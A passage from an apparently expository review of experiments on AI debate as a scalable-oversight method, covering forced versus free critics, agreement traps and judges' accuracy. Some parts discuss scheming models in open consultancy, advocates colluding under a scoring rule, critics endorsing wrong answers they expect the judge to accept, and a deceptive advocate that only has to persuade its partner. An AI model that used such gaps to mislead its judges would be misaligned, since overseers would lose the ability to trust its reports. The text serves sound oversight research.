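| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 11 of 180 (6%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 11 of 171 (6%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
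| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |

People and Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned right answers at almost the same rate, but people gained overall because they had so many wrong answers to correct. A judge would have far fewer to correct when two strong advocates agree. If people treated 100 agreed answers, 85 of them right, as they treated their own first guesses here, they would correct about five wrong answers and abandon about nine right ones. At GPT-5.2's rates, the judge would correct six or seven and abandon one. These rates are only a rough guide, because a judge may hold on to two experts' agreed answer more firmly than to its own guess. They do suggest that the choice of a particular judge matters more than whether that judge is a person or a model.

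The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the advocates could add little. Carro and colleagues do not report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would pick the true statement by itself, but Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, did so 85% of the time before reading anything. A person who asked that model and believed its answer would have done far better than the people who read a debate. But trusting the model's answer in this way would be OpenTrust again, which offers no protection if the model lies.

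Part of the experiment resembles a case in which the advocates agree on something false and the judge believes it too. The researchers told model judges to adopt a false belief and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. One advocate in every debate defended the truth but seldom persuaded these judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The best of the five large commercial models, GPT-4o, was right only 26.8% of the time after a debate. Some judges may have just been playing their assigned part, so a false belief that a model really holds might be easier or harder to correct.

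In a larger pool of people who had read a debate, 61% of all verdicts were correct, rising to 74% among verdicts given with at least 75 out of 100 confidence. A supervisor could therefore act on confident verdicts and send the others for further checks. The researchers also formed groups of three people who had read the same debate and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, which was higher than the final accuracy of people judging alone.

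### Truthful advocates on the wrong side

Carro and colleagues took special care to stop the two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 from converging on a shared position and presenting the same content in different words. They feared this might happen because developers train such models to be truthful. In the pair of statements about American policy on supersonic flight, the true one is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. A truthful advocate assigned the false statement might talk about research programmes without denying that Concorde flew. Its opponent could accept all of that, leaving the judge with two accounts of the same history.

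The instructions therefore required each advocate to argue from one of the two general beliefs, even if that belief conflicted with its knowledge, and did not allow it to concede. The advocate for the false statement had to argue as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In one debate it told the judge, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

An order to dissent may fail to produce real opposition. If the order lets the model choose what to dispute, a truthful model may raise a few side issues and accept everything important. The judge might then conclude that the strongest attack had failed. If the model must dispute the important points too, it states falsehoods that it would otherwise have avoided, and a judge who doesn't know the subject has to recognize them.

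Truthful models have tended to argue badly for wrong answers. When GPT-4 acted as a consultant for Michael and colleagues, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended a wrong answer, but only 74% if it defended a right one. The researchers suggest that judges could spot its clumsy lies but could never be quite sure that an honest consultant was honest. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues likewise found that models argued more persuasively for right answers than for wrong ones, and Kenton and colleagues note that training models for honesty may make them worse at arguing dishonestly.

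This reluctance makes forced dissent safer when the model knows the right answer, because its attack on that answer will probably be weak. It has the opposite effect when both copies believe a wrong answer, because the dissenting copy must then defend the truth while believing it is false. If models argue best for what they believe, the wrong answer has the more persuasive advocate precisely when the supervisor needs the dissenter to win.

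In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's own view affects how well it argues. They first measured the views of four models on 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked each model each question five times, took its most frequent answer as its stance, and then reworded the question. They dropped every question on which any model changed its stance after the rewording, which left 145. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides of each question, with a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

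All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own stance. The researchers also asked GPT-5 to compare arguments that a model had written for and against its stance, without saying which was which. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the model's own stance as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the other side. The researchers suggest that defending a view one rejects takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people. However, they doubt that this explanation applies to models.

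A simpler explanation is that the judge often already agreed with the advocates. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge's own beliefs influenced many verdicts. If the five models mostly share the same moral views, an advocate arguing for its own view is usually arguing for the judge's view too. It could then win with the weaker argument, which would explain both findings.

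Either explanation counts against using forced dissent to correct a false consensus. A dissenter may write a clear, well-supported case for the right answer and still lose because either it or the judge doesn't believe the case. But the high ratings also suggest that a supervisor can get useful arguments from a model even when the model disagrees with those arguments. Having the judge assess each argument on its merits before choosing an answer might help, although these experiments didn't test that.

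The experiment used questions without a right answer, so it can't show how much its results matter for oversight. If a judge sides with a model that would rather break a promise than break the law, the verdict is neither correct nor incorrect. The experiment can therefore measure persuasion, but not whether the more persuasive advocate was leading the judge towards the truth. It also can't identify a false consensus, because a stance the models share on such a question is neither true nor false. An advocate defending a moral view it rejects doesn't have to invent facts, whereas one that must attack a correct program may have to. On factual questions, the gap in persuasiveness could be larger if the opponent can expose an invented fact, or smaller if the judge has no opinion of its own.

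Speaking order also mattered. When the advocates took turns, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second speaker, in most pairings by a wide margin. A critic who responds to a proposal normally speaks second, so it might overturn correct answers merely because it spoke last. With other judges, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between turn-based and simultaneous debates. In the 2026 experiment, Llama 3.1 8B judged correctly 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. A supervisor would have to test the particular judge, or have it read simultaneous arguments in both orders.

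The 2025 experiment also let advocates choose their own side. Before some debates, the researchers described the judge to one of the models as someone likely to reject its stance. In one case, they told a model that put duty above retribution that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but seldom switched without a description. An advocate free to choose its side can therefore still defend a view it doesn't hold.

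## AI debates in which advocates may agree

A supervisor without an answer key has to let at least one advocate choose its own answer. Protocols differ in how much freedom the other advocate has.

### One side chosen, the other forced

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) considers AIs that know more than people and may be scheming (behaving well in training only to gain power later). With such an AI, it seems safer to assign it an answer to argue for than to let it pick one. Roger argues that letting it pick can also work if developers train it to make its answers and reasons as convincing as possible. An AI trained this way will choose true answers only if they are the easiest to argue for. Even then, the supervisor learns only what the AI believes, which may be mistaken.

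In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate by reusing the transcripts of their assigned consultancies and debates. They looked up which answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when it answered each question directly. They counted a consultancy as open if the consultant was defending that answer, and in each debate they treated the advocate defending it as the one who had chosen. Gemini's direct answers were right on 88% of questions about a hidden text, 84% of other text questions, and 71% of questions with images.

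Two copies of one model would usually choose the same answer, so this comparison approximates the effect of forced dissent when advocates agree on the right answer and when they agree on a wrong one. In open consultancy, the consultant convinced judges about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less accurate when the chosen answer was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

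Under the break-even rule, whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the chosen answer is right. If it is right 84% of the time, accuracy on wrong answers must rise by 5.25 percentage points for each point lost on right ones. The required gain is 2.4 points at 71% and 7.3 points at 88%.

The overall results fit this arithmetic fairly well. On questions about a hidden text, where the chosen answer was right most often, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well after both, and weaker judges did worse after debate. Kenton and colleagues still think open debate is less likely to amplify a model's mistakes in training, because judges accept fewer of them after debate.

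The researchers worked out which answer the model favoured only after these debates, so the judges didn't know it and the results can't show what disclosing the agreement would do. Judges also caught fewer of the consultant's wrong answers when the model had chosen them than when the experimenters had assigned them, probably because a model's own errors tend to be on harder questions. Experiments that assign the consultant's answers may therefore make a false consensus look easier to detect than it is.

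### A critic that may endorse the answer

Elasky and colleagues let the critic endorse the proposer's solution instead of requiring it to object. Their instructions describe the exchange as a collaborative review. Under them, both advocates can win if the solution is right and the critic endorses it, but the critic loses if it objects to a solution that the judge accepts. The proposer and critic are copies of one model. The judge is a weaker model from the same family and has access to the whole problem.

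The researchers used 976 contest programming problems, with hidden tests to check which programs were correct, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In June 2026 the researchers added competition mathematics. The table gives the judges' macro-F1 after reading only the solution, after open consultancy, and after a debate with the free critic. Qwen models come from Alibaba and gpt-oss models from OpenAI. The numbers in their names give their size in billions of parameters.

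| Task | Advocates | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
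| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy by 0.14 to 0.16 in four of the eight rows and by 0.06 in a fifth, mathematics with gpt-oss. The other three rows show no reliable gain. Debate's advantage in mathematics looks smaller when the baseline is a judge who reads only the solution. Consultancy's one-sided defence persuaded judges to accept wrong answers, so part of debate's gain over consultancy comes only from avoiding those errors. With gpt-oss, the judge did just as well with the solution alone as after the debate.

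Where debate helped, it was mostly by exposing wrong answers. Of every 100 programs the larger Qwen model wrote, about 74 were right and 26 wrong. The judge accepted 16 of the wrong ones after consultancy and about nine after debate. It rejected three or four of the right ones in both cases. Opus 4.5 was an exception. On its own it rejected many right answers to the logic puzzles, and the critic's agreement mainly helped it accept them.

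When a critic is free to choose its side, its choice is evidence. The percentages that Elasky and colleagues report for the code and logic tasks are enough to calculate how strong that evidence was.

| Advocates and task | Answers that were right | Right when the critic agreed | Wrong when the critic objected | Accuracy of the critic's stance | Judge accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
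| Gemini 3.1 Pro, logic | 63% | 88% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, logic | 61% | 74% | 92% | 78% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, programs | 74% | 91% | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120B, programs | 68% | 79% | 83% | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programs | 65% | 81% | 67% | 76% | 78% |

Even a second copy of the same model added useful information. With the larger Qwen model, answers that the critic endorsed were right 91% of the time, compared with 74% for all answers. But when the two copies of Opus 4.6 agreed on an answer, it was wrong a quarter of the time. Using the critic's stance instead of the judge's decision would have lowered accuracy by about three percentage points at most, and would have raised it slightly with the larger Qwen model (last two columns).

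Critics usually erred by agreeing too easily. Most of those that endorsed a wrong answer had adopted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the solution only within it. In one pilot debate, about a competition problem involving 25 students and candies, the proposer argued that the answer was 0 + 1 + ... + 24 = 300, which differs from the official answer. The critic confirmed the arithmetic and declared the reasoning sound, but never asked whether the proposer had understood the question.

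When advocates appear to reach a false consensus, the error is sometimes in the answer key. In the team's earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of the supposedly wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this to ambiguous tasks and faulty tests. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the first and last day of a range. Both advocates returned ten dates for 1 to 10 January and the judge accepted them, but the correct answer according to the test was nine.

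### How judges use the critic's opinion

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a free critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who reads only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims for itself. In the code experiments, gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen models met neither condition. Their critics were about as good as their judges, and the judges did less checking after a critic's argument. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31% after debate. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 67% to 53%. For the three judges that benefited, the share stayed between 88% and 100%.

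The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it used five pairs of models and both conditions failed in the same two pairs. The checking rates are also rough, because a language model scored the transcripts and nobody compared its scores with a person's.

The researchers' later analysis casts doubt on how independent the checking was. They measured the judges' recall (the share of answers of a given kind that a judge labels correctly) separately for cases where the critic was right and where it was wrong.

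| Advocates | Recall when the critic was right | Recall when the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

The critic didn't cause the whole drop, because critics tend to be wrong on questions that judges would also find hard. But the researchers suspect that judges were mostly accepting the critic's view without checking it, despite instructions to verify the solution. The judge of the larger Qwen model, whose recall fell furthest, had shown its own work in nearly every correct verdict on the programs. Even so, a judge that traces a program step by step may test only the inputs that the critic chose.

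Such dependence would be dangerous with a forced critic. The two copies of the larger Qwen model agreed on about 77 of every 100 programs, of which 70 were right and seven wrong. A critic ordered to attack all 77 would be wrong about 70 of them. If the judge then did as badly as it does when a free critic is wrong, it would reject about 37 sound programs to catch at most seven faulty ones. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since many of the 70 are easy programs on which a false attack should be easier to dismiss. But wrongly rejecting just seven sound programs would cancel the benefit of catching all seven faulty ones.

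One transcript shows how a good critic can help the judge. The task was to connect *n* points into a tree, a branching diagram. Each point has a subtree size, which counts the point itself and everything below it, and the sizes must add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1 (three points, for example, give at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5), but the proposer's program set the lower limit at *n*. When the judge read only the program, it traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the program's lower limit was too low. The judge worked out the correct limit, tried three points with a total of 3, which neither advocate had tested, and rejected the program.

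In another debate, a gpt-oss critic found a real bug, but the judge dismissed it. The program printed 4 for the input 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic named this input but misreported the program's output as 0. The judge then drew up a table of test cases in which the program recognised the input 0 and printed 1, though the program has no line that does this. The judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

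Judges can also overrule advocates who rightly agree. In a third debate, both copies of the larger Qwen model correctly described how a program worked, and the program passed all ten hidden tests. The judge claimed that the program would write to position −1 of a list, which in Python overwrites the last item, but the line before that write rules this out. The instructions told the judge to construct its own test, and the researchers suspected that this encouraged it to invent faults.

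They therefore gave the judge a simpler prompt. The judge's macro-F1 then rose from 0.69 to 0.77 after consultancy but barely changed after debate, which halved debate's advantage on this task from 14 points to 7. A critic helps much less when the judge can already evaluate the answer alone. When the 122B model itself served as judge, with the original prompt, the advantage shrank to about 3 points.

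The critic's opening statement supplied nearly all of the benefit. On the three pairs that improved, verdicts with and without the later rebuttals matched in 94% to 99% of cases. A single review also costs less than a full debate. With Gemini, the researchers estimate $0.13 per puzzle instead of $0.49, excluding the cost of the proposer's solution. Replacing the critic with a second proposer did not help. When the judge of the larger Qwen model heard from two independent consultants, each defending its own program, it did not improve significantly, and Qwen3-4B did worse.

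### A scaffolded grader, or a debate?

Julian Michael, who had led the 2023 experiments with human advocates, called this protocol a scaffolded grader in a comment. Michael accepted that open consultancy is in some ways a more realistic baseline, but thought that without an adversarial setting, researchers are only trying different ways of arranging prompts.

Elasky and colleagues replied that they hoped to train models under both their own rules and zero-sum ones. They proposed a scoring rule for training that lets the proposer and critic agree. When the two disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, neither gains, and both lose if they are wrong.

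Suppose a win adds one point, a loss subtracts one, and the judge's verdict determines who is wrong. If the critic expects the judge to accept the answer with probability *p*, whatever the critic says, then objecting earns (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* points on average, and agreeing earns −(1 − *p*). Agreeing is better when *p* is above two thirds. The critic therefore has a reason to endorse answers it expects the judge to accept, and two copies can avoid a loss by colluding but can't gain points. But because the critic is predicting the judge's verdict, it would also endorse a wrong answer that it expected the judge to accept.

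Michael also objected that macro-F1 is higher when verdicts are evenly split. The researchers checked how much of their result this could explain. On the larger Qwen model's programs, the judge accepted 86.4% of answers after consultancy and 79.0% after debate. A judge who accepted answers at random at those rates would score 0.487 and 0.498, a difference of 0.011, whereas the actual difference was 0.14. Youden's J also rose significantly in all five rows where macro-F1 had improved. The gains are therefore real, though some are smaller than the macro-F1 scores imply. Accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points on the logic puzzles, 7.6 on programs with the larger Qwen model, and 2.5 to 5 on mathematics.

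The reply settles the measurement question better than the adversary question, because the critic in these experiments had no reason to let a bad program through and had not been trained to look for one.

### Advocates who may concede

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let both advocates change sides. They asked two different models multiple-choice questions from three expert-level benchmarks and kept the 620 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. This is sampled disagreement, since each model had reached its answer alone. The judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, were much weaker and got about one in five of these questions right unaided.

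The researchers compared three ways of advising the judge. In the debate, each advocate defended its first answer for five rounds. In a double consultancy, each wrote five rounds of argument without seeing the other's. In the method they call disagreement resolution, both advocates tried to find the right answer. In each round, an advocate listed the points they disagreed on, said who had the stronger case on each, and either kept its answer or adopted the other's. The discussion ended when they agreed, or after five rounds.

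| What the verdict was based on | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own knowledge | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Independent advice from both | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Discussion with freedom to concede | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better advocate's first answer, without a judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

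After a debate with fixed positions, the judges did no better than chance at choosing between the two answers. They did better when the advocates never heard each other. One example suggests why fixed positions can waste argument. A question asked for the intermediate step in making 24 out of 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3/7, since (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24, and GPT-4o gave 6. GPT-4o had to defend 6 for five rounds and never produced a calculation that used all four numbers. Instead, it praised its approach for avoiding fractions. The judge wasn't misled, but it might have been on a question further beyond its abilities.

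Letting advocates concede raised accuracy by 13 points over holding them to fixed positions. Accuracy was higher in ten of the twelve combinations of advocates, judge and benchmark, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of those ten. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, judges did slightly better on average with independent advice than with a free discussion.

On average, a supervisor who always took the better advocate's first answer would have beaten every protocol. The supervisor would need to know which model is better, but could find out from questions with known answers. In another version of the experiment, each advocate was right about half the time, so trusting one of them throughout would give roughly 50%. The reported figures for this version average 59% for free discussion and 42% for fixed positions, so free discussion contributes something beyond deference to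 the stronger model.

Jiang and colleagues also prove three theorems about such discussions. Let *T* be the chance that both advocates end up with the right answer, *D* the chance that they still disagree at the end, and *q* the chance that the judge then picks the right side. If the judge accepts every consensus and otherwise picks one of the two answers, its accuracy is

*T* + *q* × *D*.

With fixed positions, *T* is zero and *D* is one, so only *q* remains. The researchers assume that *q* is one half for a judge with no ability.

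One theorem states that consulting advocates is guaranteed not to hurt a judge only if at least one of them is more capable than the judge. The proof gives a counterexample in which two advocates are each right half the time and always settle on the first one's answer. A judge who would be right 70% of the time alone, but accepts any consensus, is then right only 50% of the time. Another theorem follows directly from the formula. If the advocates nearly always agree, *D* is close to zero, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the advocates.

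The main theorem states that free discussion is at least as accurate as debate if the judge is sufficiently weak and the advocates are well calibrated. Calibration is measured by a score β, the average squared difference between the probability that an advocate gives the right answer and the outcome, which is one if it chooses that answer and zero if not. An advocate that follows its own probabilities can err only when this difference is at least one half, and each such case adds at least a quarter to the sum being averaged. It therefore errs with probability at most 4β, and both advocates are right with probability at least 1 − 8β. If β is 0.02, that is 84%, compared with 50% for a judge that tosses a coin.

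The guarantee is much weaker for real models, because it beats a coin toss only if β is below 0.0625. In the experiment, advocates could rate their confidence no higher than "high", which the researchers counted as 75%. Even a confident, correct answer therefore scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625, and the measured score can never fall below that. Scores ran from 0.07 to 0.14 when an advocate kept or adopted the right answer, and from 0.41 to 0.55 when it kept or adopted a wrong one. The theorem explains how freedom to concede could help a weak judge, but the evidence that it does comes from the experiment.

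### Agreement traps

The advocates reached agreement in at least 96% of the discussions, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, then accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. It had been instructed to check whether the shared reasoning was sound and was allowed to choose another answer. In terms of the break-even rule, it overturned almost no consensus, right or wrong, so the advocates in effect made the decision.

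Nearly all of the wrong verdicts came from what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which a discussion ends with both advocates on the wrong answer. In each of these discussions, one advocate had started with the right answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three benchmarks, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on a wrong answer about six times in ten. A supervisor could limit the damage by recording the advocates' first answers and being more suspicious of a consensus that began as a disagreement than of one that was there from the start.

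Concessions help only if advocates give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The researchers report how often each model kept or changed its answer in a round, so one can calculate how selectively it conceded.

| Advocate | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

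GPT-4o conceded almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so its concessions gave the judge almost no useful information. Kimi K2 Thinking conceded far more selectively, which probably helps explain why its pair did better. Telling an advocate to resist or seek agreement didn't seem to help much, changing the judge's accuracy by about one point at most on one benchmark. Models more recent than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, may be harder to talk out of a right answer, but a supervisor would have to measure this before relying on their concessions.

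Stronger judges were more accurate when the advocates had fixed positions. The researchers added GPT-4 as a judge for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 and ranked the three judges on each benchmark by how well they answered alone. Free discussion was on average 6.3 points more accurate than debate for the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate for the other two. A judge who can follow the arguments loses accuracy when the advocates agree between themselves, because nobody is left to defend a right answer that one of them has dropped.

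Jiang and colleagues assume that their advocates follow instructions and reason honestly, and acknowledge that a dishonest model could exploit either protocol. Letting advocates concede may be riskier if a model is dishonest. A deceptive advocate in a debate has to persuade the judge while an opponent objects, but when advocates may concede, it only has to persuade the other advocate, and the judge will almost certainly agree with them.

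### Comparing forced and free critics directly

None of these three experiments compares a critic that must object with one that may agree, on questions where the advocates agree. Kenton and colleagues included an opponent on every question and never let it agree. Elasky and colleagues always let the critic agree. Jiang and colleagues discarded the questions on which their advocates gave the same answer. Comparing results across the three would not isolate the effect of letting the critic agree, because the experiments also differ in their models, tasks and judges.

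An experimenter could start with the 976 programs by the larger Qwen model. Its two copies agreed on about 755 of them, of which roughly 685 were correct and 70 were faulty. The experimenter could show the same judge each of these 755 programs with the critic's sincere endorsement, with an attack that the critic wrote under orders, and with that attack plus a note that the critic had found nothing wrong before receiving the order. Comparing the verdicts would show how many false consensuses and how many true ones each version overturns. With only 70 faulty programs, an overturn rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 11 points. For the correct programs, a rate of 5% would have a margin of less than 2 points, so even one run would give a fairly precise estimate of the harm from overturning true consensuses.

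## Studies that vary how much models are told to disagree

Two other kinds of experiment come close to that comparison. In one, a group of models discusses and answers a question, and researchers vary how strongly the instructions push the models to agree or disagree. In the other, researchers tell a critic to find fault with a piece of work and count how many of its objections are true.

Both setups differ from a debate before a weaker judge. In the first, a group of models chooses an answer by vote or through a judge that is usually as capable as the others, so a bad objection only does harm if it misleads a model that might have solved the problem alone. In the second, a critic looks for faults, often with no opponent to defend the work, and counting its true and false objections doesn't show what a reader would conclude from them.

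### Instructions to agree or disagree

Liang, He and colleagues (2023) noticed that a model asked to reconsider its answer usually repeats it. So in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, they had one copy of GPT-3.5 answer a question, told a second copy that it disagreed with the answer, and let a third copy judge. In one question, the model has to say how many turns a circle makes when it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. Dividing the circumferences gives three, but the trip around the larger circle adds a fourth. On 200 questions with similar traps, GPT-3.5 was right 26% of the time alone, 29.5% when it answered several times and took a vote, and 37% after a debate.

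Liang and colleagues then varied how strongly they told the models to disagree when translating Chinese sentences that invite a literal mistranslation, such as "Eat up an enemy division" where "eat up" means "destroy". Translations improved when the instructions encouraged the models to contradict each other. But telling them to disagree on every point, which produced disagreement about 99% of the time, did not give the best translations. The researchers suspected that such debates become more about winning than about finding the truth.

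Results on trick questions are a poor guide to ordinary ones, because the break-even rule is easy to satisfy when the first answer is right only 26% of the time. At that accuracy, an opponent helps if it overturns wrong answers at more than about a third of the rate at which it overturns right ones.

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) tried the same method on a wider range of questions. On average, GPT-3.5's final answers were less accurate than the first copy's opening answers, because the second copy objected even when the opening answer was right. They then told the second copy to agree with the other models X% of the time. On 376 medical exam questions, raising X improved accuracy by about 15%. Setting X to 90 moved the method from worst to best of the seven they tested on the full medical exam set. On 50 of the counter-intuitive arithmetic questions,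 however, more disagreement helped.

The number of options may explain part of the difference. The arithmetic questions offered two answers, so a successful objection to the wrong answer left only the right one. The medical questions offered four, so ruling out one wrong answer still left two others.

Smit and colleagues chose the 90% figure using a subset of the medical questions. It carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral 8x7B, a model from another developer, and the instruction had almost no effect on another discussion method, so 90% should not be treated as a general setting. The instruction also makes objections rarer without specifying which tenth of the answers a model should dispute. This helps most if the model saves its objections for the answers it doubts.

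### What an assigned opponent corrects and spoils

In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) ran the 2023 method on six sets of questions, three of them with images, and recorded how often debate corrected a single model's wrong answers and how often it made right answers wrong. These are the two rates in the break-even rule. The last two columns show how many times higher the first rate had to be than the second for debate to break even, and how many times higher it was.

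| Questions | Accuracy alone and after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Ratio needed | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 76.6% → 81.9% | 51% | 9% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| MMLU (mixed subjects) | 86.8% → 89.5% | 52% | 5% | 6.6 | 10.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.3% → 76.4% | 67% | 20% | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| OKVQA (images) | 88.3% → 89.8% | 42% | 4% | 7.5 | 10.9 |
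| VQA-v2 (images) | 77.5% → 81.0% | 41% | 7% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| ScienceQA (images) | 86.0% → 89.4% | 56% | 5% | 6.1 | 10.8 |

An assigned opponent therefore raised accuracy on all six sets. This is some of the best evidence for forced dissent, but dissent could improve answers more easily here than in oversight, for two reasons. The judge was presumably no weaker than the advocates, and the original answer came from one model, whereas an answer on which two models agree is more often right and so harder to improve. Debate also used about four to six times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). A single model could have used those tokens to answer several times and take a vote, and Smit and colleagues found that debate does not reliably beat such voting.

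Fan and colleagues later used dissent more sparingly. In their system, one model answers and then must argue for a plausible alternative. A small classifier checks both arguments for signs of hesitation, such as hedging words, and triggers a full debate only when the answer looks doubtful. The system used up to 92% fewer tokens than the methods they compared it with and was up to 13.5% more accurate. When advocates agree, a supervisor could similarly order a short dissent and check how strong it is before involving the judge.

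Other tests of adversarial instructions have had worse results. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), models that simply exchanged and revised answers beat a single model on most datasets. An adversarial method often did worse than a single model when the models were weak, such as Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers argue that conflicting arguments can disrupt a chain of reasoning that was going well.

### Models that give in to one another

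Models left to discuss a question without an assigned opponent may change very few answers. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) describes a panel of three copies of GLM-4.6 that debated 200 questions. Before the debate, the majority was right on 152 questions and wrong on 48. The panel lost six of the right majorities and corrected five of the wrong ones, so accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. Wrong majorities were 2.6 times as likely to change as right ones, but the ratio had to be 3.2 for accuracy to stay the same.

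Some models correct a shared mistake far more readily than others. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave small groups of models logic puzzles in which each character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies, or a spy who may do either. The models assigned a role to every character, argued about one character at a time, revised their answers and voted. A model that started in a right majority ended with the right role more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time, but the weaker Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of the groups. At Flash's rates, discussion would do more good than harm unless over nine in ten majorities were already right, while at Flash-Lite's rates it might barely help.

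Wu and colleagues also found that groups that started without a clear majority ended with about 8.5 percentage points more of the roles right, after adjusting for other factors. This seems to support seeking out early disagreement, though some of the benefit may have come from a stronger model, such as GPT-5, which decided the answer when a vote produced no winner.

If models tend to give in, a supervisor needs to know when their agreement is worth accepting. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026) propose ending the discussion once the entropy of the models' answers falls below a threshold that rises with the size of the group. Entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of models that favour each answer, and it is zero when all the models agree. For seven models and four options, the threshold is about 1.25, so a 4–3 split (0.99)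 ends the discussion and a 3–2–2 split (1.56) continues it. For three models, the threshold is 0.69, so even a 2–1 split (0.92) continues the discussion.

With this rule, seven copies of Phi-4-mini, a small model, answered 45.0% of ten-option questions correctly, compared with 39.0% for one copy. But on yes-or-no questions about legal contracts, a single GPT-5-mini was right 83.4% of the time, while three copies reached only 80.6% under the best voting rule. Bilgin and colleagues gave every group the same instruction to engage critically, so their results concern when to accept agreement, not how much dissent to encourage. Entropy can also be low whether the models found the right answer or gave in, which is how the agreement traps described earlier arise.

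### Competing or cooperating to find errors

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, changed what the advocates were trying to achieve. Two models had to decide whether another model's response contained a mistake. In one task, for example, the response was a mathematics problem that had to meet a list of requirements. In the main experiments, one of the two models also served as judge, under one of three sets of instructions:

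- In competitive debate, each advocate defends an assigned verdict and tries to win.
- In consensus-seeking debate, the models exchange verdicts and revise them towards agreement.
- In collaborative debate, each advocate still has a verdict to defend, but it must also adopt the other side's valid points, name a way its own argument could fail, and state its confidence. A program checks its quotations.

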